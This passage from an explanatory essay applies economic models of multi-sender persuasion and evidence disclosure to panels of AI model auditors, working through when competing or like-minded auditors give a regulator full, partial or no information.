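In the band between them, around the threshold, one auditor or the other always wants to say more, because a little information could change the decision. The band is narrower when c is larger.

| c | Posteriors acceptable to both | Least informative equilibrium at a prior of 0.3 | Wrong decisions per 1,000 models |
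|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0 and 1 only | Full disclosure | 0 |
| 6.25 | Up to 0.1, and from 0.9 | 0.1 (75% of models) and 0.9 (25%) | 100 |
| 16 | Up to 0.25, and from 0.75 | 0.25 (90%) and 0.75 (10%) | 250 |
| 25 or more | A range that includes 0.3 | No disclosure | 300 |

When c is below 4, the band covers every belief except certainty, and the auditors disclose everything, as if they shared no cost. When c is between 4 and 25, they must disclose something but can leave some doubt. When c is 25 or more, the prior is acceptable to both auditors, so they can stay silent.

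When c is 16, the regulator ends up assigning a 0.25 probability of being dangerous to 900 models and 0.75 to the other 100. It allows the 900, of which 225 are dangerous, and restricts the 100, of which 25 are safe. It is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 30% when it gets no reports.

That is a poor result for two audits, but it is better than the regulator would get from either auditor alone. The deployment-minded auditor would say nothing. The restriction-minded auditor would move the regulator's belief to 0.25 or 0.5. The regulator would then restrict 200 models, half of them safe, and still make 300 mistakes in total. Competition helps the regulator here, though it falls well short of producing full disclosure.

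The shared interest also has to be strong. At the prior of 0.3, keeping outsiders completely uninformed is worth 0.21c to each auditor. The auditors stay silent only if c is at least 25, which means they value the outsiders' ignorance at more than five times what they would gain from winning the decision. Even partial disclosure requires them to value it at 0.84 times that gain or more. An auditor with a mild concern about hazardous details and a strong view about the model would disclose everything.

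This argument assumes that the outsiders see whatever the regulator sees. A confidential channel to the regulator would remove the shared harm. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two rival developers, announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first reported them confidentially to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Although they are developers rather than auditors, the case shows that fierce competitors can agree to withhold something from the public while still telling the government.

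### How much overlap is too much?

The example is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose that two auditors' payoffs each have a shared part and an opposed part, which counts positively for one auditor and negatively for the other. If a further test changes the expected value of the opposed part, one of them gains through that part. That auditor holds back only if it would lose at least as much through the shared part. A posterior is therefore acceptable to both when, for every further test, the shared loss is at least as large as the opposed gain.

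Gentzkow and Kamenica use this to show that giving the opposed part more weight can remove posteriors from the common list but cannot add any. More opposition can therefore shrink the set of equilibria toward full disclosure.

A regulator can learn from this which direction to push in, but not how much doubt a given overlap will cause. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a number, but for a different kind of panel, in which a user consults several AI models, each with its own bias. In one example, a doctor's AI advisers all aim to make patients better, but each also favors a particular company's drugs. Since each drug has one manufacturer, the biases cancel out when we average the advisers' payoffs, leaving the doctor's own goal.

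Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's payoff. If any one adviser could also tell the user everything she needs to choose correctly, then in every equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of the best she could get. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to full disclosure, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average, plus the constant, is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so full disclosure could raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

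We can apply this to auditors who partly care about the truth. Suppose the regulator can restrict a model, approve it or order further audits, and each auditor gets the regulator's payoff plus a bias. One auditor gains an extra 0.4 from restriction and loses 0.4 from approval, and the other has the opposite bias. These biases cancel when the two auditors' payoffs are weighted equally, so the regulator always makes the best decision. But if both auditors also gain 0.1 whenever the regulator orders further audits, no choice of weights can cancel that shared bias. The closest fit to the regulator's payoff is still off by 0.05, so the regulator could lose up to 0.1 per decision, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1.

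This is reassuring if the shared bias is small and the auditors put real weight on getting the answer right. The auditors in the running example put no weight on it, so no average of their payoffs resembles the regulator's. They still disclose everything, but they do so because their interests are opposed.

The effect of a small overlap in interests also depends on whether the regulator reads every report. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver listens to only one of several senders, and each sender wants to be chosen. They compete by offering more information until they have revealed everything that matters to the receiver. Senders with perfectly aligned interests can still hold back, but any misalignment, however small, prevents this. By contrast, when the regulator reads all the reports, two auditors with a large enough shared cost can disclose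 nothing even if they disagree about the decision.

### Opposed on one question, agreed on another

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants to know only one thing. If it wants to know several, the auditors may reveal some completely and leave others vague.

Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two firms that advertise competing products at the same price. Either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. A consumer can buy either product or neither. The consumer's tastes are private, so the firms can influence only the chance of a sale.

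Consider what the firms want the consumer to believe when just two of these states are possible.

- If either both products are bad or only the second is good, the firms are opposed. The second firm wants the consumer to think that its product is good, while the first firm would lose sales. The consumer learns the truth.
- If either only the second is good or both are, the firms are opposed again, since the first firm wants the consumer to think well of its product and the second would rather be the only good choice. The consumer learns the truth here too, although the first firm would prefer that nobody revealed anything.
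- If the products are either both bad or both good, the firms agree, because both sell more when the consumer thinks that both are good. They can leave the consumer in doubt.

When all three states are possible, the consumer always learns whether the second product is the only good one. If it isn't, the consumer may remain unsure whether both are good or both are bad. Gentzkow and Kamenica's formulas imply that the firms may stop disclosing when the consumer's probability that both are good is as low as about 0.59. A sale is already likely at that probability, and neither firm wants to risk losing it by disclosing more.

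Ravindran and Cui give a similar example about two car manufacturers, along with a general condition. There must be two independent questions, and the senders must have zero-sum interests in the first whatever the receiver believes about the second. Those beliefs may change how much is at stake, but not what each sender wants. As long as payoffs aren't linear, the receiver then learns the full answer to the first question in every equilibrium, but may not learn the answer to the second.

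For auditors, the shared question could be whether their methods are any good. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model would fail the best tests available, and whether passing them is good evidence of safety. Two auditors with opposite views about the model may both earn their living from those tests. One gains from showing that the model fails and the other from showing that it passes, so the regulator learns the result. But both would lose work if the regulator came to doubt the tests, so both could keep quiet about the tests' weaknesses and leave the regulator unsure whether passing is good evidence of safety.

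Auditors could keep quiet about real doubts of this kind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, all of which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Such criticisms are public, but a regulator may lack a good estimate of how much they matter for a particular report, and the auditors are usually best placed to supply one.

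Auditors with a shared interest in hiding doubts about their methods will do so only as long as neither can use those doubts to get the decision it wants on the model. Suppose the regulator would restrict any model whose tests it didn't trust. An auditor that wanted the model restricted could then get its way by discrediting the tests, including its own. It would stay quiet only if it expected the damage to its business to outweigh its gain from the restriction. So auditors are most likely to leave out doubts about methods when those doubts wouldn't affect the current decision, though they might affect later ones.

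### When the regulator can compromise

A compromise does not necessarily give rivals a reason to hold back. In Ravindran and Cui's trial example, the attorneys disclosed everything because they shared an interest in avoiding a mistrial. But Ravindran and Cui warn that this reasoning fails if the senders are jointly best off when the receiver is unsure, and that it is then easy to construct payoffs that let them reveal very little.

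Two attorneys who both find a mistrial tolerable won't necessarily let one happen, as Gentzkow and Kamenica's method shows. Suppose that a regulator can approve a model on condition that it undergoes further audits. A correct final decision is still worth 1 to the regulator and a wrong one 0, while conditional approval is worth 0.8 either way. The regulator therefore allows the model if its posterior is below 0.2, restricts it above 0.8 and chooses conditional approval in between. With no reports, the posterior stays at 0.3 and every model gets conditional approval.

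Suppose each auditor values its preferred decision at 1, the opposite decision at 0 and conditional approval at 0.9. Both do far better from conditional approval than from a coin toss between the other two. Yet the restriction-minded auditor can run a test that moves the regulator's probability that a model is dangerous to just above 0.8 for nearly 167 of 1,000 models and to just above 0.2 for the rest. The first group is restricted and the rest keep conditional approval, so the auditor risks nothing by running the test. The deployment-minded auditor can then expose a few more dangerous models in the second group, which brings nearly all the others below 0.2 and gets them approved. Neither auditor will leave the regulator at an intermediate probability, and the only posteriors acceptable to both are 0 and 1.

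Both auditors stay silent only if neither would rather win outright. This could happen if further audits brought both enough work. Each would then prefer conditional approval to any other outcome, and neither would have a reason to disclose anything that might end it. The regulator would approve all 1,000 models conditionally and get 0.8 from each, instead of the 1 it would have got with full disclosure.

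In the example with malicious outsiders, the information itself left both auditors worse off, so even an auditor who badly wanted to win could find that a test wasn't worth running. Here, information has no such downside, and an auditor can try to win without giving up the compromise. These calculations assume that an auditor can refine its rival's test. If tests must be independent, silence still fails for the same reason, because a silent rival has no results that could interfere.

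### Which equilibrium would auditors reach?

Even when auditors can hold back in equilibrium, full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so a regulator would want to know which to expect. When one equilibrium is more informative than another, the auditors all prefer the less informative one, however much they disagree about the model, because any auditor who preferred the more informative one would have disclosed the extra information itself.

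Gentzkow and Kamenica find it appealing to assume that senders settle on a least informative equilibrium, but say the right assumption may depend on the setting. Their main results compare whole sets of equilibria. In *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2019) go further and call the full-disclosure result "too good to be true". In their model, several experts can access the same facts and choose how many to reveal, and the decision-maker uses everything it hears.

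The argument relies on *weakly dominated* choices. A choice is weakly dominated if it never does better than some alternative, whatever the others do, and sometimes does worse. Suppose two auditors can each issue a report numbered from 0 to 4, and each report includes everything in the lower-numbered ones. One auditor wants the regulator to learn what is in report 1 and no more, and the other wants it to learn what is in report 2 and no more. Each auditor likes an outcome less the further it is from that auditor's ideal.

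If both issue report 4, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. But for the second auditor, report 2 is just as good as report 4 if its rival issues report 4, and better if its rival issues anything less. An auditor who thinks there is even a small chance that its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too. The first auditor can rule out everything above report 1 in the same way, so the regulator ends up with report 2. The regulator learns as much as the more forthcoming auditor wants it to know, and the other auditor adds no information.

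When payoffs are more complicated, the auditors may have to repeat this reasoning several times, each time ignoring the choices they have already ruled out. Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, describe a version in which a manager needs an expert's support for a project. If the options form a single ranking and nobody is indifferent between any two, only the experts' favorite equilibrium survives. Hu and Sobel consider the manager's favorite equilibrium an implausible prediction in many cases. In a zero-sum contest, however, the same reasoning still leads to full disclosure.

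Hu and Sobel acknowledge that their procedure assumes highly rational experts, and that its result can depend on the order in which choices are ruled out. Audits also often can't be ranked, and their extension to that case requires a condition on payoffs that is restrictive for persuasion problems. Still, auditors would need some outside pressure to coordinate on an outcome that they all like less, so a regulator that sees a possibility of partial disclosure should probably plan for it.

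### Silence with and without a deal

Auditors can hold back in equilibrium without having agreed on anything, because none of them would gain by saying more, given what the others have said. When auditors collude, they agree on something that at least one of them would otherwise abandon. Both can happen in the example with malicious outsiders. The table shows the auditors' expected payoffs when c is 16.

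| Outcome | Restriction-minded auditor | Deployment-minded auditor | Wrong decisions per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 3.36 | 4.36 | 300 |
| Only the restriction-minded auditor tests | 3.40 | 4.00 | 300 |
| Least informative equilibrium | 3.10 | 3.90 | 250 |
| Full disclosure | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

Both auditors would do better by staying silent than they do in the least informative equilibrium, because silence saves them the shared cost. But the restriction-minded auditor would break an agreement to stay silent, since running a test would raise its payoff from 3.36 to 3.40. The auditors would therefore need a way to enforce the agreement, such as a contract or a side payment. If a regulator could prevent all such agreements, its mistakes would fall from 300 to 250 per 1,000 models. The remaining 250 would still occur because they don't result from such agreements.

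The auditors may also both stay silent without a deal if they report in turn. If the restriction-minded auditor goes first and flags models at a posterior of 0.5, its rival can respond with a slightly more revealing test that brings nearly all of them back below the threshold. The first auditor would then have informed the outsiders and gained almost nothing, so it stays silent instead, and its rival is content to do the same. If the deployment-minded auditor goes first, it stays silent and the other auditor runs its own preferred test, which produces the outcome in the second row of the table.

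Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, find the same pattern more generally, for decision-makers with a finite list of actions. When senders move in turn, there is typically only one equilibrium outcome. It is never more informative than what they would reveal by moving simultaneously, and with two states it is always less informative. In the example, the regulator makes 300 mistakes whichever auditor reports first, as many as it would make with no audit.

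## Does another auditor always mean more information?

A regulator that suspects an auditor of withholding information might hire a second one. If every auditor can run any test and refine its rivals' tests, adding an auditor can only shorten the list of regulator beliefs that all the auditors accept. If auditors have fewer options, competing auditors can reveal less than colluding ones would, and two rivals can reveal less than either would alone.

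### Firms that test only their own product

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two pharmaceutical companies. Each sells a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other drug. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug works for, or say nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

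| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If both say nothing, the cautious patients don't buy and the companies split the rest. If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients its drug works for. Among the other 80%, those who always buy turn to company 2, which then sells to 40% of patients. Each company does better by saying nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed, because some cautious patients would then buy. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, they would tell patients everything.

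The result would change if each company could also test its rival's drug. If neither company disclosed anything, either one could raise its own share from 25% to 40% by revealing which patients its rival's drug worked for. Full disclosure would then be an equilibrium.

More competitors can help too. With three companies, each would get 16.7% of patients if all stayed silent, but a company that revealed would get 20%, so at least one would reveal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a model where each sender discloses information about the quality of its own proposal. Senders disclose more as their number grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

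Two auditors would be in the drug companies' position if they competed for contracts and each could validate only its own methods. Both might win more work if clients knew which methods were sound, but neither would want to be the first to validate its own.

Separate scopes can also undo the zero-sum result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a biological danger and 125 have a cyber danger. The two dangers are independent, so 25 models have both and 300 have at least one. Only the deployment-minded auditor can test for the biological danger, and only the restriction-minded auditor can test for the cyber danger. If both reveal everything, the regulator restricts 300 models. But if the deployment-minded auditor says nothing, the regulator restricts only the 125 models with a cyber danger. It thinks each of the others has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so it allows them all, including 175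 with a biological danger. Full disclosure is therefore not even an equilibrium, although the auditors are completely opposed. Both proofs of the zero-sum result assumed that each auditor could reveal the state alone.

### Competition compared with collusion

Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition that the drug companies fail to meet. They call a set of available tests *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the other auditors reveal, each auditor alone can bring about any outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal and that the auditors could produce together.

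For example, suppose each auditor can run the same noisy test as many times as it likes, with independent errors. The condition holds because an auditor can reach any higher total, however many runs the others have done. It fails if each auditor can do at most 100 runs, because two auditors can reach 200 together but neither can alone. It also fails if an auditor that tests at all must do at least two runs. If the others have done two, an auditor can't bring the total to exactly three.

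The *collusive outcome* is the one that maximizes the sum of the auditors' payoffs, and Gentzkow and Kamenica assume there is only one. They prove that if the available tests are Blackwell-connected, no equilibrium is less informative than the collusive outcome, whatever the auditors' preferences. If the tests are not Blackwell-connected, there are some preferences for which competition reveals less than collusion.

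The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. The auditors' total payoff is higher under collusion, so at least one auditor must be better off there than in the equilibrium. Because the tests are Blackwell-connected, that auditor could produce the collusive outcome alone by adding to what the others reveal. It would gain by doing so, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

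For the second part, suppose the condition fails. Then there is an auditor, a set of tests by the others, and a more informative outcome that this auditor can't reach by adding to those tests. Let that outcome be worth 1 to the auditor, adding nothing 0, and every other outcome −1. Let all the other auditors be indifferent. The auditor then adds nothing and nobody has a reason to change, but colluding auditors would choose the more informative outcome.

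These preferences are contrived, and a weaker condition is enough if the regulator knows a little about what auditors want. Suppose each auditor either always prefers more information or always prefers less. Competition then never reveals less than collusion, as long as each auditor alone can reveal at least as much as all of them could together. Auditors no longer need to be able to reach every outcome in between.

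Even when the condition holds, colluding auditors might reveal different facts that are more useful to a particular regulator than what competing auditors would reveal, because Blackwell's order can't rank every pair of outcomes. The result also covers only auditors who don't choose their tests at random.

A cap on each side's testing can leave a question unsettled even when one side wants the truth to come out. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and its competitor doesn't. Doubts about the ingredients' safety hurt the first company more than they help the second, so the first would settle the question alone if it could. If each company can run only a limited study, the first runs the largest one it can and the second runs none, although two studies would maximize their joint profits. The first would pay the second to run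 its study, but the example assumes that they can't write such a contract. Two auditors with equal but limited time on a model could end up the same way, leaving the regulator with half the testing it could have had.

### Facts that mislead on their own

Auditors can also fail to inform the regulator when they all want the same thing. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a case with two facts. Every firm most wants the public to know both, but would rather it knew neither than only one.

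If any firm can reveal both facts, one firm will, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. But if each firm can reveal at most one fact, silence is also an equilibrium, because a firm that revealed a fact alone would produce the outcome everyone likes least.

For auditors, the first fact could be whether a model can plan a serious attack, and the second whether its safeguards would stop anyone from using it that way. An auditor who can study only the model's abilities may fear that reporting them without the second fact would cause needless alarm, while one who can study only the safeguards may fear that its findings would mean little without the first. If each expects the other to stay silent, neither reports.

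This failure is easier to fix than the drug companies'. The auditors only need to talk to each other, because once each expects the other to report, neither wants to back out. If the drug companies agreed to reveal, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to enforce it. A regulator that banned all contact between auditors to prevent collusion would also prevent the conversation that solves the two-facts problem.

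### Speed and thoroughness

In the newsroom example, two news organizations cover the same event. Each can publish immediately using public information, or wait and investigate. Each has a one-in-four chance of having good reporters, and the audience later goes to whichever organization it thinks has better ones. Good reporters investigate faster, so the audience can judge them by the length of the delay.

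This makes investigating risky. An organization that investigates has a three-in-four chance of revealing that its reporters are weak, and when it does, a rival that published immediately looks better by comparison and wins the audience.

Each organization gets 4 for winning the audience, or 2 if they split it. Each also values the accuracy of what the public learns, with weight λ. Gentzkow and Kamenica's measure of accuracy is 1 if neither investigates, 2 if one does and 3 if both do. If λ = 0.5 for both organizations, their expected payoffs are as follows.

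| | Rival publishes fast | Rival investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Publish fast | 2.5 | 4 |
| Investigate | 2 | 3.5 |

Both publish fast and get 2.5 each, although each would get 3.5 if both investigated. Only an organization with λ above 1 would investigate regardless of what its rival did.

Gentzkow and Kamenica suggest an embargo that lasts until even weak reporters could have finished. Readers then can't infer quality from the delay, so publishing quickly no longer wins an organization any audience. With λ = 0.5, both organizations would investigate. An organization that cared nothing about accuracy might still not investigate, because the embargo removes the reward for speed without adding one for thoroughness. The tests become Blackwell-connected only if each organization can also report what the other's investigation would have found.

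The same thing could happen to auditors of a newly released model if careful work exposed their weaknesses and quick work didn't. Unlike an embargo, which sets the earliest date for a report, a deadline sets the latest date. If the deadline falls before careful testing can finish, every auditor has to publish quick work, including those who would have preferred to take longer.

### More auditors, or more disagreement

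Gentzkow and Kamenica show that when a regulator adds an auditor to its panel, or replaces one with another whose interests are less like the rest, the least informative equilibria cannot become less informative. This holds provided that the tests are Blackwell-connected and every auditor has access to exactly the same tests, with the same errors.

The result can fail without that second requirement. Suppose again that auditors can run a noisy test any number of times, with independent errors. The first auditor would most like the regulator to see no runs, and the second would most like it to see one. For both, a total of two is second best and every other total is worse. With only these two auditors, a total of two can't be an equilibrium. If the second auditor contributes any of the runs, it would rather drop one, and if the first contributes both, it would rather drop both. Totals of zero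 and one aren't equilibria either, so the regulator sees at least three runs.

If a third auditor joins who is impartial about how much the regulator learns, it can do two runs while the others do none. This is an equilibrium because neither of the others can remove those runs or wants to add more. The regulator may therefore see fewer runs than with only the first two auditors.

Ravindran and Cui find similar failures when auditors' tests are independent and their interests aren't zero-sum. Adding an auditor can then create an equilibrium that is less informative than any equilibrium without it. Making two auditors' interests more opposed can also produce equilibria that are less informative for the regulator, even though complete opposition would bring full disclosure.

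*On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) shows by example that adding senders can reduce the information revealed if senders report in turn, choose their tests at random or can't correlate their tests.

If a decision-maker can make a panel of experts zero-sum by adding one more, Ravindran and Cui advise choosing the expert who disagrees most with the others, because the resulting competition reveals everything that matters for the decision.

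### Rivals with only a few tests

Complete opposition isn't enough, however, if auditors have too few tests. Ravindran and Cui show this with an example in which two auditors start from a 0.5 probability of danger. The first gets 1 if the regulator's posterior is 0.25 or 0.75, and loses 1 if it is 0.26 or 0.74. The second has the opposite payoffs, and both get 0 at every other belief.

Each auditor can stay silent, run a strong test or run a weak one. The first auditor's strong test moves the regulator's belief to 0.25 or 0.75, and the second's moves it to 0.26 or 0.74. The weak test, which both can run, moves it only to about 0.487 or 0.513. All the tests are independent.

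Either auditor alone would run its strong test and always get 1. When both are present, each can use its weak test against the other's strong test. If the first auditor's strong test has moved the regulator to 0.75, a weak result in the other direction brings the regulator down to exactly 0.74, where the second auditor wins. The first auditor can prevent this only by giving up its strong test, and the second faces the same threat. In the only equilibrium, both run the weak test.

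Suppose the regulator restricts the model whenever danger is at least as likely as safety, as in the running example. With either auditor alone, it would decide correctly about 75% of the time. With both, it would decide correctly only 51% of the time.

The example shows that opposed interests can't guarantee full disclosure without a sufficient range of tests, though few auditors would have payoffs that depend on whether a probability is 0.74 or 0.75. Ravindran and Cui also show that the range needn't be very wide. If each auditor can repeat one informative test as often as it likes, or reveal the state outright, almost all zero-sum payoffs that depend on a binary decision again lead to full disclosure. So an auditor that can run a single imperfect test any number of times can be more useful to the regulator than one that can run several different tests only once each.

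### Reporting in turn

If auditors report one after another, the effect of adding an auditor depends on its place in the order. In the example with malicious outsiders, the auditor that favored restriction stayed silent when it went first because it feared that disclosing would prompt its rival to reveal more. Li and Norman show that adding a later auditor can also leave the regulator with less information than the first would have provided alone.

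In their example, the decision-maker has four options and switches between them at probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. These could be a regulator's options for a model, from unconditional approval to a ban. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.8. If the first auditor were the only one, it would run a test that lowers this probability to 1/2 in 40% of cases and raises it to 1 in the other 60%.

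A second auditor then joins and reports last. If the regulator's belief is 1/2, this auditor will run a further test that moves it to either 0 or 2/3. To avoid that, the first auditor runs a weaker test that never leaves the belief at 1/2. This test moves the belief to 2/3 in 60% of cases and to certainty in only 40%. The second auditor has no reason to test further at either belief, so the regulator learns less than it would have from the first auditor alone.

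If the same two auditors report in the opposite order, they disclose everything. The auditor that now goes first leaves the regulator with no doubt because it knows its rival would exploit any that remained.

More generally, Li and Norman prove that, except for unusual preferences, adding an auditor who reports before all the others can't make the outcome less informative. With only two states, the outcome is always at least as informative as before. Adding an auditor later in the order can make it more or less informative. The order matters because an auditor added at the start faces the responses of all the others but doesn't change how they respond.

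Extra rounds of rebuttal add little in this model. Letting an auditor report earlier as well as later doesn't change which beliefs the regulator can end up with. It can still help the auditor choose among those beliefs when there are more than two possible states. Li and Norman point out that auditors in their model can put everything they know into a single report. Rebuttals may be more valuable when arguments are too complex for that, as they often are in court.

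A regulator that can't control the order in which auditors report can use a simple check from Li and Norman. It looks only at the beliefs short of certainty where its decision changes. If, at each of these beliefs, at least one auditor would prefer full disclosure, every equilibrium is fully revealing in any order. In the running example the only such belief is 0.5, where the regulator restricts the model and the deployment-minded auditor would rather reveal the truth. The two opposed auditors therefore disclose everything, whichever goes first. However, Ravindran and Cui find some zero-sum contests in which auditors must disclose everything if they report simultaneously but not if they report in turn.

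### Advisers whose biases cancel

Collina and colleagues give a more encouraging answer for a user who consults several AI models. Their 2ε guarantee from the previous section applies when the user's payoff is within ε of some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, give or take a constant. The set of all such averages with no negative weights is called the *convex hull* of those payoffs.

Adding an adviser can never make this condition harder to meet, because the average can give that adviser a weight of zero. If the new adviser's bias offsets one that the others share, the condition becomes easier to meet and the user's guaranteed payoff rises. Her actual payoff could still fall when an adviser joins, but not below the guarantee.

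Collina and colleagues suggest two ways the condition might hold. The biases might be opposed, as with the drug companies that sponsor a doctor's advisers. Or each developer might try to match the user's goals but err in a random direction, so that the errors average out. By their formula, the second way would require 275 advisers for a regulator with three possible decisions and two states to be 95% sure that the simple average came within 0.1 of its own payoff. That is a worst-case figure, but a panel of five or six auditors would still have to rely on opposed biases.

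Their experiments suggest that a mixture of models can represent a person's preferences better than any one model. They prompted a language model in 100 different ways to rate films, then compared the ratings with human averages. The best weighted average had 71% less squared error than the best single set of ratings, but a simple average did worse than that set. In separate simulations with up to six advisers, the user's payoff never fell below the predicted minimum, even in the worst equilibrium. Adding a second adviser usually raised that worst-case payoff significantly.

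These results apply only partly to auditors. The theorem assumes that all the advisers see the same evidence and that any one of them could teach the user her best decision. This is less demanding than Blackwell-connectedness, because an adviser only needs to be able to switch to one particular report. But auditors with separate scopes would still not meet the assumption, since none of them could supply the whole answer.

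Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which the user compares the advisers and then consults only the best one, who no longer has to be able to tell her everything. She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could have given her, because any adviser could get her to choose them by offering the same service. A regulator could imitate this by comparing audit plans and choosing one. But the advisers in this version care about the user's decision, not about being chosen, so the result doesn't cover auditors who mainly want the fee.

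Auditors also differ from developers in how they can commit. A developer fixes a model's weights before release, which Collina and colleagues treat as committing to a way of answering. An auditor would have to commit by other means, such as publishing its test plan in advance and following it.

Finally, the advisers must take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge initially thinks a defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. The prosecutor's and defense attorney's payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds with no error. But if each attorney acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge already plans to convict. The defense attorney groups half of the guilty defendants with the innocent ones, which is the most the group can include and still be acquitted. The judge is then wrong in a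 third of cases, as often as with no evidence. If the attorneys had anticipated each other, the judge would have made no mistakes. A regulator that kept its auditors unaware of each other could lose the benefit of hiring more than one.

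## What if auditors can hide results or must pay for tests?

In the setup so far, test results become public and tests cost nothing, so auditors can limit what the regulator learns only by choosing which tests to run. Real auditors can leave results out of a report and have to pay for testing.

### Why silence can give an auditor away

Suppose an auditor has studied a model, and the regulator knows this. The auditor has found that the probability of danger is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and the regulator initially thinks each finding equally likely. The auditor wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible. It can prove its finding or say nothing, but it can't lie.

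If the regulator read nothing into silence, its estimate would stay at the average, 30%. An auditor that had found 10% or 20% would therefore report it. Silence would then mean a finding of 30%, 40% or 50%, which average 40%, so an auditor that had found 30% would report it too. That would raise the estimate after silence to 45%, so an auditor that had found 40% would also report. Only an auditor that had found 50% would gain nothing by reporting, so the regulator would infer 50% from silence. Economists call this *unraveling*.

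Unraveling depends on a skeptical regulator, but competition between auditors can partly replace that skepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied informed parties who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every state, at least one party wants that state known. The two auditors in the running example meet this condition when both know the truth, because one wants to prove that dangerous models are dangerous and the other wants to prove that safe models are safe. Even a regulator that inferred nothing from silence would decide correctly, because whenever its default decision was wrong, one of the auditors would gain by proving it.

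Full disclosure can also happen when the auditors want the same thing. If a skeptical regulator knows that two auditors who favor deployment have the test results, they can't hide a danger from it. In the earlier case, two such auditors kept the regulator uninformed by never running a revealing test.

### Hidden results from visible tests

A single auditor's freedom to withhold results changes nothing if the regulator knows which test the auditor ran. The same is true of several auditors in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model with an unlimited choice of tests, as long as they can prove their results and don't choose their tests at random.

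An auditor gains nothing by hiding a result here, because the regulator knows that a result exists and can assume the worst. An auditor that wants to leave the regulator in doubt can do so just as well by running a less informative test. Auditors must therefore still disclose everything when their interests are zero-sum, but can still withhold information when they share interests.

However, the regulator has to know about every test. If an auditor could run ten tests in secret and report only the most favorable, the regulator would not know which auditor to suspect of hiding results, or which tests the hidden results came from.

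### When the regulator can't tell whether an auditor found anything

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed how this kind of doubt stops unraveling. Suppose the auditor in the first example has a finding only half the time. Otherwise it has nothing to report and can't prove that it has nothing.

In a thousand such audits, the auditor has no finding in 500, where the average probability of danger is 30%. If it also hides its 200 findings of 40% or 50%, the regulator's estimate after silence is about 34%. The auditor therefore reports a finding of 30% but gains by hiding findings of 40% and 50%, so the unraveling stops there. If the auditor had a finding in nine audits out of ten, the regulator's estimate after silence would be higher, at about 43%, and the auditor would hide only findings of 50%.

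The zero-sum result also no longer holds because of this doubt. In the running example, suppose each auditor has an independent 50% chance of finding proof of whether a model is dangerous, and reports any proof that favors its side. If two auditors published everything they found, the regulator would know the truth about 750 of 1,000 models. It would allow the other 250, of which 75 are dangerous. The table shows what happens when the auditors can hide proof.

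| Auditors | What silence means | Wrong decisions per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| One restriction-minded | 18% chance of danger, so allow | 150 |
| One deployment-minded | 46% chance of danger, so allow | 300 |
| One of each | 30% chance of danger, so allow | 150 |
| Two restriction-minded | 10% chance of danger, so allow | 75 |
| Two deployment-minded | 63% chance of danger, so restrict | 175 |

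With one auditor of each kind, the restriction-minded auditor exposes 150 of the 300 dangerous models. Its rival finds proof of danger for 75 of the other 150 and hides it. The regulator makes as many mistakes as it would without the rival. Two restriction-minded auditors do as well as two that publish everything, because they hide only proof that a model is safe, and the regulator allows those models anyway.

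*Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2013) studies this problem for experts who differ in how likely they are to learn the truth and in which decision they want. It finds that the best panel may consist of experts with the same agenda rather than conflicting ones.

Like-minded auditors can also serve the regulator better when it has more than two possible decisions. We can return to the five findings and suppose that the regulator wants only an accurate estimate. Two auditors study the same question, and each has an independent 50% chance of learning the answer. The regulator's average squared error is 88 squared percentage points if both auditors want a low estimate, and 100 if one wants a low estimate and the other a high one. With opposed auditors, only one is willing to report any given finding that would move the regulator's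 estimate, and the regulator learns nothing when both are silent. When both want a low estimate, either may report a low finding, so their silence is a stronger sign that the answer is high.

A like-minded second auditor helps because it may find what the first one missed. If either both auditors found the answer or neither did, the second would add nothing, but a rival in its place would report what the first wanted to hide. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, a follow-up by Bhattacharya, Maria Goltsman and Mukherjee, considers experts whose chances of being informed are correlated in this way.

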